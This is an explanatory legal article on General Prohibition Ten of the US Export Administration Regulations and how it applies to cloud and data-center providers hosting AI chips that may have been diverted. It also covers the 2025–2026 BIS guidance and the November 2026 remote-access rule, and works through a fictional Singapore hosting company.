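# General Prohibition Ten of the US Export Administration Regulations: what cloud and service providers may not do once they know AI chips were diverted

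## The rule and the terms it depends on

General Prohibition Ten (GP10) is a rule in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. It forbids anyone from selling, using, storing, financing or otherwise servicing an item covered by the EAR while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, US export rules in connection with that item. GP10 applies to non-Americans and to people who have not exported anything.

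The rule is decades old, and US officials have applied it to aircraft and marine survey equipment. It now matters to companies that house and run AI computers. Many buyers need US permission to obtain the most capable AI chips, and the company that runs the chips in a data center may know little about how its customer got them.

### Licenses, lists and the agency behind them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR cover more than "dual-use" items, which have both civil uses and military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. Under the Code's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, they cover almost any item that warrants control and that no other US agency exclusively controls.

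An export license is permission for a particular transaction, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants on application. Most trade does not need one. BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the general prohibitions of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), allows a person to proceed without a license unless the regulations affirmatively require one. Whether they do depends on five kinds of fact: what the item is, where it is going, who will end up with it, what that user will do with it, and whether the person is supporting a weapons program or a military-intelligence user in some other way, such as by financing it. A transaction that would otherwise need a license may qualify for a license exception, a standing permission that anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying.

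Exporters classify an item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, falls under 3A090, and a server with eight H100s falls under 4A090.

In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS stated that exporters need a license to send advanced computing items to any entity that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China), even if the entity receives the items somewhere else (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces the requirement to an interim rule that took effect on November 17, 2023. Companies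 had begun to doubt that it still applied because the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule moved it from one section of the EAR to another, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered that the 2023 requirement remained in effect after the move.

Whether an export needs a license is also separate from how likely the license is to be granted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to send certain AI chips to China and Macau, but exporters of those chips still have to apply.

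The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license, often when none would otherwise be required. Because this requirement depends on who the buyer is, an exporter who checks only the product and the country will miss it.

### How an item comes to be subject to the EAR

GP10 applies only to an item "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines that phrase in *Part 734* as the items and activities over which it has jurisdiction. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license, because a license is required only where some other provision requires one. BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, made this point when it proposed the phrase in *Export Administration Regulation; Simplification of Export Administration Regulations* (1995).

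Items subject to the Export Administration Regulations include those of US origin and those shipped from the United States. A foreign-made item is also covered if it contains more than a minimum share (the "de minimis" level) of controlled US content.

The foreign direct product rules are the most important basis for US jurisdiction over AI chips. Under these rules, BIS has jurisdiction over a chip made in Taiwan that has never been in the United States if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It also has jurisdiction over certain products of a plant, or of a major component of a plant, if the plant or component is itself a direct product of such technology or software. A chip can therefore be subject to US law because of the machine used to make it. Since the makers of advanced chips rely heavily on American design software and production equipment, the rules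 cover a great deal of foreign output. Some of the rules also depend on the destination or the parties to the sale, so two identical foreign-made chips can have a different status depending on who is buying.

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as an American supplier shipping a server to Malaysia. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as the Malaysian recipient sending the server on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as the recipient handing the server to another company in Kuala Lumpur, and the item need not move. Diversion is the general word for the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or place that its authorization did not cover, and it can happen through any of these three.

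### A fictional case

Suppose a Singapore company hosts and runs 128 servers in a Malaysian data center for a customer that pays it $1 million a month. Each server holds eight H100s, which makes 1,024 chips in total. The servers cost $250,000 each, or $32 million altogether. The Singapore company provides the building, power, network and engineers, but it did not sell or ship the servers.

In the sixth month, an employee receives an email suggesting that the true purchaser of the servers is a Chinese company on the Entity List, that somebody hid this from the exporter, and that nobody obtained a license. The email does not prove any of this. The customer has paid on time, and the servers are running.

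### The elements of the prohibition

GP10 has four elements, and a violation needs all of them.

GP10 applies only if someone has exported, reexported or transferred in-country an item subject to the EAR, or is going to. In its 1995 notice, the Bureau of Export Administration explained that General Prohibitions Four through Ten apply to all items subject to the EAR, whether or not they are on the control list, unless otherwise specified. In the Singapore company's case, the chips are the obvious concern, but GP10 could also cover the network switches and cables that came with the servers if supplying them to the hidden purchaser also broke the rules.

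GP10 applies only if there is a violation of the EAR, of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which is the statute behind them, or of an order, license, exception or other authorization issued under either. The violation can be anyone's, but it must be "in connection with the item". GP10 covers a violation that "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur". The email describes a past violation, an unlicensed export that other people arranged. If the customer then asked for the servers to be crated for unlicensed shipment to Shenzhen, a second violation would be intended, and the company could breach GP10 by helping to move the servers, even before they left the building.

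No time limit appears in the text for past violations, and a later sale of the item does not end the prohibition.

The third element is an act on a list of fifteen named acts and a catch-all. The commercial acts are selling, ordering, buying, lending and financing. Others involve moving the item, including exporting, transporting, forwarding and removing it. The list also covers storing, using, concealing and disposing of the item. The catch-all is to "otherwise service" it. How much that phrase covers is uncertain, and the answer matters a great deal to a data center. Doing any of these acts "in whole or in part" is enough.

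An act can breach GP10 without contributing to the underlying violation. Storing the item with the necessary knowledge is enough. Section 764.2(b) separately covers people who cause, aid or abet a violation, but it would be hard to argue that a host aided an export that was complete before the host installed the chips.

The last element is knowledge, which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The person must have it at the time of the act. If the Singapore company had no knowledge in the first five months, its hosting in those months did not breach GP10, whatever the truth about the purchaser, and the email cannot change that. Once someone reads the email, however, the engineers could be acting unlawfully by continuing the same work.

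### The twin provision, section 764.2(e)

The EAR contain the same rule twice, with slightly different wording. Part 736 lists it as the tenth general prohibition (GP10). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, which deals with enforcement, lists it as a violation in section 764.2(e), under the heading "Acting with knowledge of a violation". Another passage in Part 764 describes GP10 as a restatement of section 764.2(e).

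| | GP10, section 736.2(b)(10) | Section 764.2(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Includes exporting and reexporting by name | Leaves out those two words, but adds negotiations to facilitate any of the listed acts |
| Items | Subject to the EAR, and already exported, reexported or transferred in-country, or due to be | The same movements, past, present or imminent, and also any item "otherwise subject to the EAR" |
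| Violation | Past, imminent or intended, in connection with the item | The same |
| Further rule | No reliance on a license or exception after notice of its suspension or revocation | None |

Of these differences, the clause on negotiations is the most likely to put a provider in violation. Suppose that, after the email, the Singapore company wants to be rid of the servers and opens talks with another data center about selling them for the customer. If the company has knowledge of a violation by then, the talks themselves can violate section 764.2(e), even if they end without an agreement.

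That clause is fairly recent and does not appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 764.2* (2011). Congress put it into ECRA at 50 U.S.C. 4819(a)(2)(E), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Export Enforcement Provisions* (2020) rewrote section 764.2 to match the statute. BIS did not add the clause to GP10, but in practice this does not protect a provider, because conduct that violates section 764.2(e) is a violation whether or not it also falls within GP10.

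### Where the rule came from

GP10 took its present place in the regulations in 1996, when the Commerce Department completed a rewrite of the EAR. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, described it as the first comprehensive rewrite in over 40 years. The project began with a 1993 report to Congress on export strategy, which called for simpler and more user-friendly regulations. Under the old rules, all exports were prohibited unless a general license covered them or the bureau had granted a specific one, and the license requirements were scattered through many chapters. The rewrite permitted exports unless the regulations prohibited them, and it gathered the license requirements into ten general prohibitions.

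The Bureau of Export Administration published its draft in May 1995 and an interim rule, *Export Administration Regulation; Simplification of Export Administration Regulations*, on March 25, 1996. It later gave exporters until December 31, 1996 to comply.

The 1995 draft of GP10 listed nearly the same acts as the modern rule and covered the same violations, whether past, imminent or intended. It lacked the words "in connection with the item", so one could read it as prohibiting any dealing in exported goods by a person who knew of some violation somewhere. The words had been added by the time of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), and they limit the rule to violations connected with the particular goods. On the text, then, a provider's knowledge that one customer's servers were diverted does not make it unlawful to run another customer's.

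The 2010 version still referred only to items "exported or to be exported". The current version adds reexports and in-country transfers. The old wording already covered a server that had left the United States, so the addition matters more for foreign-made goods that were never exported from the United States, including many AI chips.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 originally authorized GP10. After it lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency economic powers until ECRA replaced most of the act in August 2018.

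### How GP10 differs from the other nine

Most of the other general prohibitions concern the movement of goods. One, Two and Three apply to controlled items sent to a country or buyer for which a license is required. Five applies to prohibited end users and end uses, including sales to parties on the Entity List, Six to embargoed destinations, and Eight to goods in transit through certain countries. Four and Nine forbid violating BIS's orders or the terms of a license. GP10 instead applies when a violation has already occurred or is about to occur, often by someone else, and restricts what anyone who knows of it may do with the item.

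The trade lawyer George Thompson, in *What You Need to Know About EAR General Prohibition 10*, gives the example of an exporter that mistakenly ships a controlled item without the required authorization. Once the exporter discovers the mistake, it can no longer service or support the item. The foreign customer, even if it owns the item and meant to do nothing wrong, may not use, sell or dispose of it without BIS's authority after learning of the original violation.

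GP10 can also apply when the first export was lawful. Thompson also describes a Russian airline whose Boeing aircraft had entered Russia lawfully. After the United States tightened its rules in February 2022, the airline flew them to China and back in breach of the new restrictions. BIS then warned that refueling, maintaining, repairing or providing spare parts for those aircraft would violate GP10, as would the airline's continued use of them on domestic routes.

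General Prohibition Seven most resembles GP10. It forbids people to store, use, finance, service or transport things, in almost the same words. But it binds only "U.S. persons", and only where their work would support certain weapons programs or military-intelligence users. GP10 has neither limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in Part 764, in a passage on old equipment in Libya, that GP10 covers every person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party".

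The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has acted on that reading. In its 2020 *Partial Remand and Final Denial Order*, BIS found that Nordic Maritime, a Singapore company, had knowingly violated the EAR. One of the charges, under section 764.2(e), was that the company had transported and used American survey equipment in Iranian waters. The case supports applying the rule to a foreign company and to mere use of an item. It is weaker support for action against a bystander, because Nordic Maritime had itself carried out the unlawful reexport, which the fictional host in Malaysia has not done.

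Part 736 also provides that no license exception overcomes GP10. The exceptions in part 740 overcome the first three prohibitions, and a few also overcome the embargo, nuclear and Entity List controls. A provider can lawfully continue with a tainted item only if BIS permits the particular activity. It cannot authorize itself by checking that it meets a list of conditions, as an exporter using an exception can, and the prohibition applies in full until BIS answers.

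## Deciding whether a violation is attached to the chips

A provider that becomes suspicious about a customer's chips has to work out whether anyone broke US export rules in connection with them. If nobody did, and nobody intends to, GP10 does not prohibit the provider from running the chips, even if the customer behaves oddly.

To find out, the provider has to establish who exported the chips, when, to which country, for whom, and under what license. The date alone can determine whether there was a violation. In October 2026, BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for H100s sent to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, introduced one. It added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which advanced chips need a license, because BIS considers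 the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can still receive chips in those countries without a license, provided that the shipper reports the transaction.

### How a chip acquires a violation

The most obvious violation is exporting the chips without a required license. AI chips can need a license because of the destination country, the recipient's corporate parent, or an Entity List company's involvement in the transaction. In the fictional case, Malaysia may have been an acceptable destination when the servers arrived, but the email still suggests a violation because the alleged purchaser is both Chinese and on the Entity List.

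An exporter can commit this violation without knowing it. Under the 2023 version of the headquarters requirement, the exporter needed a license only if it knew at the time of shipment that the chips were going to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. For the most powerful chips, BIS has since moved the requirement to a section where, as Hogan Lovells points out, liability is strict, so an exporter violates the rule even if a front company deceived it about the real recipient. The Singapore company therefore cannot assume that the chips were exported legally because an honest seller made careful checks.

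Lying to the seller can also be a violation. Section 764.2(g) of the EAR forbids false statements and the concealment of material facts in connection with an export, whether a person deceives US officials directly or through someone else. A buyer might, for example, give the exporter a false end-user certificate, which the exporter then relies on in its export filing. Since May 2025, BIS has advised exporters to seek end-user certificates before doing business with new customers for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). A host that can get a copy of the certificate can compare the end user named on it with the company whose staff are logging in to the machines.

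A violation can attach to chips that left the United States lawfully if they are later reexported or transferred in-country without a required license. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese ties lawfully imports a server, then hands it over to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the next hall of the same data center. That transfer requires a license. A host is more likely to notice this kind of violation than an unlawful export because the transfer happens in the host's own building. Since November 2026, a change in who receives computing power from the chips can also be a violation, even if the hardware stays with the same company.

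Finally, someone can break the conditions of a license that BIS granted. BIS's January 2026 review policy (Federal Register, 2026) gives an idea of how demanding those conditions can be. It covers exports to China and Macau of chips such as Nvidia's H200, with a total processing performance (TPP, the EAR's measure of computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. For case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that the recipient will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries, have an independent US laboratory test the chips, and ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau combined as it ships to US customers. If BIS writes the screening promise into a license and the Chinese data center then lets in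 a user it should have refused, a violation can attach to the chips even though their export was lawful. If the exporter never believed the promise, the false certification is a violation from the start.

Before January, BIS applied a presumption of denial to these applications, meaning it would normally refuse them. It kept that presumption for reexports to China and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s approved for Shenzhen than for its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. Exporting to either place without a license is a violation, and a host cannot defend itself by saying that BIS would probably have granted one.

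### Resale and later changes in the rules

GP10 has no exception for good-faith buyers. Someone who buys diverted servers without knowing their history does not breach the rule by using them, because a breach requires knowledge, but the violation stays attached to the servers. Crowell & Moring say a missing authorization "taints" a chip. The word fits the rule, which depends on what happened to the item and what each person dealing with it knows.

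Suppose the customer in the fictional case sells its 128 servers to a German university that has never heard of the hidden purchaser, and the university asks the Singapore company to keep running them in Malaysia. If the email is true and gave the company knowledge, the university can lawfully use the servers, but the company cannot lawfully service them. Once the company explains why it is withdrawing, the university may have knowledge too. A buyer several sales later could argue that the old violation is no longer "in connection with" the item, but the wording sets no point at which the connection ends.

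A later relaxation of the rules does not erase a violation, because GP10 covers a violation that "has occurred". H100s that someone shipped to Shenzhen without a license in 2024 still carry that violation, even though an exporter who applied today might get a license. Stricter rules, likewise, do not turn an earlier lawful shipment into a violation. Servers that reached Malaysia lawfully in 2025 did not acquire a violation on November 19, 2026, when Malaysia joined the list of destinations that need a license. However, their owner may now need a license to transfer them to another Malaysian company, even if it would not have needed one before that date. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

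The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a license for advanced chips sent to any country, creates a harder case. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but left it in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. Read literally, an exporter who sent H100s to a purely Malaysian company during those eighteen months, with no license and no applicable exception, violated the EAR, and General Prohibition Ten applies to anyone who services the chips knowing this. BIS has shown no sign of taking that view. In 2026 it confirmed that its non-enforcement policy covers these shipments, and it would find it hard to penalize a host for servicing chips because of a violation it had told the exporter it would ignore. The risk looks small, but it depends on BIS's continued restraint, because the decision not to enforce the rule did not make those exports compliant.

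### The 2026 dispute over foreign subsidiaries

For chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, the same drafting problem led to a public argument about whether any violation had occurred.

The control list divides advanced chips into a more powerful group, 3A090.a, which includes the H100 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and a less powerful one, 3A090.b. The 2023 headquarters requirement covered both groups. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for 3A090.a chips into the same section as its new worldwide requirement, but left the requirement for 3A090.b chips where it was. Some companies concluded that when BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also suspended the relocated requirement. Under that reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy the weaker chips but could buy the strongest ones without one. It is hard to believe that anyone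 at BIS intended this, but a badly drafted rule can have unintended effects.

The issue became public at the end of May 2026. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters reported that an anonymous paper dated Friday, May 29, had circulated in Washington with the claim that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS responded that Sunday with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS argued that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements had never applied to the headquarters requirement, because that requirement was older than the rule.

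Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disagreed. He wrote that the loophole had allowed Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries to buy Blackwell chips without a license, and that they had very likely bought them in large numbers. One source in the chip industry told Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that government officials worried that companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy the chips legally. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described a week of argument within the administration over whether the loophole had existed.

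*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, argues that if these sales had needed a license all along, as BIS said, American firms appeared to have sold the chips illicitly. Lawyers interviewed for Liu's South China Morning Post article, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026), regarded the BIS statement as more of a clarification than a new restriction. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) likewise treats the 2023 requirement as still in force, but acknowledges that the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had created real ambiguity. Greenberg Traurig warned that the confusion might have led companies into inadvertent violations, and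 advised them to review past sales and consider disclosing any problems to BIS.

BIS has the better argument on the text alone. The requirement stayed in the regulations, and BIS could not repeal it by announcing that it would not enforce the rule that had moved it. McGuire's reading is more persuasive as a complaint about fairness. BIS said in May 2025 that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but took a year to explain that one requirement in the affected section still applied. An exporter facing a penalty for a sale in that year could reasonably argue that BIS had not given fair warning.

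That argument is less useful to a data center operator, because GP10 depends on whether a violation occurred, not on whether BIS could punish the person who committed it. In theory, an operator could be servicing chips involved in a violation even if their seller had an excellent defense.

The answer may also depend on the seller. Nvidia told Reuters that the May 2026 statement changed nothing for it because BIS had already imposed a license requirement on it by letter. That makes direct sales by Nvidia to these subsidiaries less likely. But many buyers get Nvidia chips inside servers that other companies build and distribute. A letter addressed to Nvidia does not obviously bind those companies, so the dispute over the regulation's meaning still matters for their sales.

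BIS repeated its position in the November 2026 rule, which described the headquarters requirement as existing law and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. This removes the ambiguity for new shipments, but it does not settle what exporters had to do between May 2025 and May 2026, because an agency's later account of its own rule is evidence of its position and not a ruling on it. Morrison Foerster considers "contestable" BIS's claims in the November rule about the legal status of earlier data centers whose Chinese customers used the chips remotely.

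Until BIS gives further notice, its May 2026 statement does not require bona fide data center operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced chips, as long as their activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR. Hogan Lovells infers that these activities would not breach GP10. FDD objected that the allowance lets Chinese firms go on using chips they should never have received, and urged the Commerce Department to start cutting off their access.

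The allowance does not cover selling, lending, financing or transporting the chips, all of which GP10 also forbids, and BIS did not define a "bona fide" operator. The most important limit may be the phrase "because of this guidance." The allowance covers a host that reads the statement and realizes that a customer that is openly the subsidiary of a Chinese company should have had a license. The Singapore company instead learned of its problem from an email about a concealed purchaser on the Entity List, and it would be unwise to assume that BIS meant to cover that.

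### The May 2025 guidance on Chinese-designed chips

The subsidiary dispute was about how chips were sold, and most of those chips were American designs. For advanced chips that Chinese companies design, BIS argues in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* of May 13, 2025, that the violation probably happened during manufacture, before any sale.

BIS believes the foreign direct product rules probably give it jurisdiction over any Chinese chip powerful enough to fall under ECCN 3A090, because the chip's designers, its factory or both likely relied on American technology.

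BIS then follows the chip through production. The designer sends its design files to a foundry, which makes the chip and sends it back to the designer or on to a seller. BIS considers it highly probable that both steps needed a license. It adds that one of the companies involved may have a "footnote 1" or "footnote 4" designation on the Entity List. These footnotes mark companies, including Huawei, for which BIS has extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, and a license may be necessary when such a company takes any part in the transaction. BIS concludes that unless someone obtained the licenses, the design or production of the chip likely involved at least one violation, and GP10 then applies to everyone who deals with the chip knowing this.

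BIS presumes that GP10 applies to three of Huawei's data-center AI processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and it called this list illustrative. The guidance extends to any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a company that is located or headquartered, or has its ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, even if the chip was made elsewhere. BIS also noted that GP10 can apply to boards, servers and other assemblies.

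Suppose a Malaysian customer openly buys a server of Ascend 910C processors from Huawei, imports it with the correct local paperwork and rents space for it in Kuala Lumpur. In BIS's view, a host that keeps the server running risks breaching GP10, even though nobody has smuggled anything or lied about the end user and no American company has sold a chip.

How convincing BIS's inference is depends on the chip. The guidance gives general reasons and does not describe how any particular batch was produced. There is public evidence that some of Huawei's supply involved evasion. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* discusses the diversion of chips made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to Huawei as an example of how Chinese firms can use front companies and intermediary design firms to get around the controls. Huawei's place on the Entity List further strengthens the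 inference for the Ascend chips. For a little-known Chinese design company that is not on the Entity List, BIS relies more heavily on its general claim about how widespread American software and equipment are. That claim is plausible for the industry as a whole but may be wrong about a given chip.

The document's footnote mistakenly replaces the words "has occurred" in GP10 with an ellipsis, so the quoted rule seems to cover only future violations, while BIS's whole argument concerns past ones. This would confuse a reader who relied on the footnote, but it has no legal effect because the regulation itself includes the missing words.

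The one exception is that BIS will not take enforcement action against people who obtain one of these chips solely to find out what it can do, for example through destructive testing. This exception is for research on individual chips, so a company that bought a rack of Ascends to see how well they ran its customers' workloads could not safely rely on it. License exceptions do not authorize dealings in these chips or in any other item that GP10 covers.

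### How a buyer could rebut the presumption

BIS advised anyone without their own authorization to check with the supplier before dealing with one of these chips. The supplier should confirm that authorization exists both for the transfer of production technology from the designer to the foundry and for the transfer of the finished chip from the foundry to the designer or another supplier. If both transfers were authorized, the reason for presuming a violation largely disappears.

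Two other answers follow from BIS's reasoning, although BIS did not mention them. A buyer could show that the chip falls below the 3A090 thresholds, which a laboratory can help to determine. Or it could show that the chip is not subject to the EAR, because neither its design nor its manufacture involved the relevant American technology. The second would require detailed knowledge of the foundry's software and machines, which few buyers could get.

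Crowell & Moring accept that a buyer can overcome the presumption but expect this to be difficult. The documents belong to the designer and the foundry, and neither has much reason to show them to a customer. If BIS is right about how these chips are made, the US licenses that a Malaysian company would need to request from Huawei do not exist. BIS also did not explain what counts as confirmation. A supplier's written assurance has some value, but relying on it would be risky for a buyer with good reasons to disbelieve it.

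### China's response and the argument over knowledge

When BIS announced the guidance, it first declared that using the Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls, but it removed those words from its press release within days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*. The edit softened the announcement but changed little for providers, because BIS left the guidance itself in place and addressed it to people and companies "in the United States and abroad".

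China still objected. On May 21, 2025, a spokesperson for its Ministry of Commerce said that anyone who carried out the US measures, or helped to, would be suspected of violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law and would bear legal responsibility. That law gives the Chinese government broad discretion to penalize companies for obeying foreign restrictions against China. A cloud provider with customers or staff in China may therefore risk a US penalty if it services an Ascend server and a Chinese penalty if it refuses. The threat may also make the presumption harder to rebut, because a Chinese supplier could worry that answering a buyer's questionnaire about US licenses would count as helping to implement the US measures.

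Lawyers have mostly discussed whether BIS can give everyone knowledge of a violation by publishing a document. Peter Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, thinks BIS has in effect done this. Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that GP10 typically came up in the past when a company discovered and disclosed its own unlawful export, and then had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave permission. BIS began to use GP10 differently in March 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of the EAR. Anyone who serviced a listed aircraft after that would find it hard to claim ignorance. Lichtenbaum thinks the chip guidance follows the same logic.

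He compares these announcements to "is informed" letters, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain transactions. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) likewise calls the guidance an industry-wide version of such a letter. Nvidia received an individual letter in 2025 about its H20 chip.

The comparison is useful but has limits. A company can hardly deny having received an "is informed" letter, but a small hosting company in Johor may never have visited the website where BIS posted the chip guidance. The aircraft list was also far more specific, identifying individual planes, each with its own flights to Russia. The chip guidance identifies three models and a broad category, and encourages readers to infer that each chip in that category was involved in an earlier violation. A provider that has read the guidance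 will struggle to deny that it was aware of a high probability of a violation, which is enough for knowledge under the EAR. Even so, the guidance cannot establish that a violation occurred. If a batch of chips was properly licensed, or was never subject to the EAR, GP10 does not apply to it, whatever its owner believed.

Lichtenbaum concludes, more harshly for buyers, that a company may be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorized the chip's production. BIS may well approach a case this way. But that would in effect require the buyer to prove that there was no violation, and nothing in the wording of GP10 shifts the burden of proof to the buyer.

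According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have gone further in meetings with industry groups, saying that most activities with some connection to one of these chips would raise a GP10 issue. Their examples included a company that exports a component that someone else builds into a server containing an Ascend chip, and a company that provides updates for software that supports the chip's use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear. In the first example, the company deals with its own component, while the alleged violation is connected with the chip. He suggests that BIS publish its interpretation and its reasons, so that companies can at least see what they are supposed to comply with.

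BIS does not appear to have done so. As of early December 2026, it also does not appear to have brought a case under the guidance, revised the guidance or added chips to the list. It had promised to update the list as needed, though, and Crowell & Moring expected it to name more chips.

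## When renting out computing power is itself a violation

Until November 2026, a provider could usually rent lawfully held chips to a Chinese company without a US license, even if it would have needed one to sell the company the same chips. BIS regarded computing power as a service, and the EAR mostly control goods, software and technology. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 ended this for large rentals. An operator that knowingly supplies enough computing power to Chinese companies without a license can now violate the EAR even if its chips were bought, shipped and imported correctly. GP10 can then apply to other businesses that deal with those chips.

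### The older position on cloud computing

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion (its written answer to a question about how the EAR apply) that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls therefore did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the hardware would have required a license.

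The position follows from the definition of an export. An engineer in Shenzhen who logs in to a server in Malaysia sends data and receives results, but the server stays in Malaysia. BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. It found no export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, so long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

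Under the headquarters requirement, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a license to buy a single H100, but it could rent a thousand of them from a local data center without a license.

The opinions covered only the rental. A provider still had to get its chips lawfully and follow the conditions of any license, including any limits on remote users. The opinions also would not help the Singapore company in the fictional case if the email is true, because the suspected violation is the export of the servers to a hidden purchaser, which happened before anyone logged in.

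### Weapons, military intelligence and AI training

Some rentals were unlawful even under the older position, because General Prohibition Seven and the underlying section, 744.6, cover services as well as goods. An American cloud company would breach them by knowingly renting servers to a Chinese missile designer without a license, even if no goods crossed a border. A Malaysian company with no American staff would not breach them by doing the same, but its American supplier would need a license to send it chips if the supplier knew the missile designer would use them.

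On May 13, 2025, the day it published its guidance on Chinese-designed chips, BIS issued a policy statement applying these controls to AI training. It warned that training AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country could assist weapons programs or military intelligence. Exporting advanced chips to a foreign infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider that would use them for such training might require a license. A provider that already had the chips might need a license before using them for that training, and a US person might need one to help. In each case, the requirement applied only if the person knew that the model was for a weapons or military-intelligence use or user.

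This warning was narrow, because a provider can often find out that its customer is Chinese but will rarely know that a model in training is meant for a missile program. The statement did not cover renting chips to a Chinese company for a commercial chatbot unless the provider knew more. But it did treat a new use of chips already in a data center as an in-country transfer, and BIS based the 2026 rule on the same idea.

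### What section 744.24 requires

The 2026 rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer in-country an advanced AI chip or computer if the person doing so knows that the item is for a data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to or for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS says it will review applications case by case. (The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order adopted that term.)

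BIS has therefore not declared that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley says the rule materially narrows the older position without entirely overturning it. The license requirement still applies to the chips, but a change of end use within a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer, so an operator can need a license even if the chips never move.

The section covers the chips in ECCN 3A090, including the less powerful group, and the computers in ECCN 4A090. It also covers related software and technology, and some products that contain such chips but are classified elsewhere on the control list. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A company cannot avoid the section by building a US-origin chip into a foreign-made server and arguing that the server's American content is too small to matter. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual *de minimis* allowance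 is unavailable when there is knowledge of the prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

Whether a customer is covered depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Singapore research office of a Shenzhen company is covered, while the Shanghai office of a Dutch company apparently is not, although other controls may apply to it. Indirect access is also covered. If a Singapore reseller rents a thousand chips and passes the capacity on to a Chinese company, the data center is providing computing power to that company. The restrictions apply to data centers anywhere that serve companies from countries under US arms embargoes, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described them as applying to data centers in those countries.

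Data centers in the United States may be an exception in practice. BIS writes that the control applies to data centers "wherever located". But if an American company buys chips at home and installs them in Virginia, nobody has exported them, reexported them or transferred them within a foreign country, so it is hard to see what would trigger the license requirement. If that reading is correct, a Chinese company could still, subject to the controls on weapons and military-intelligence support, rent a large cluster in Virginia even when it could not rent the same one in Johor.

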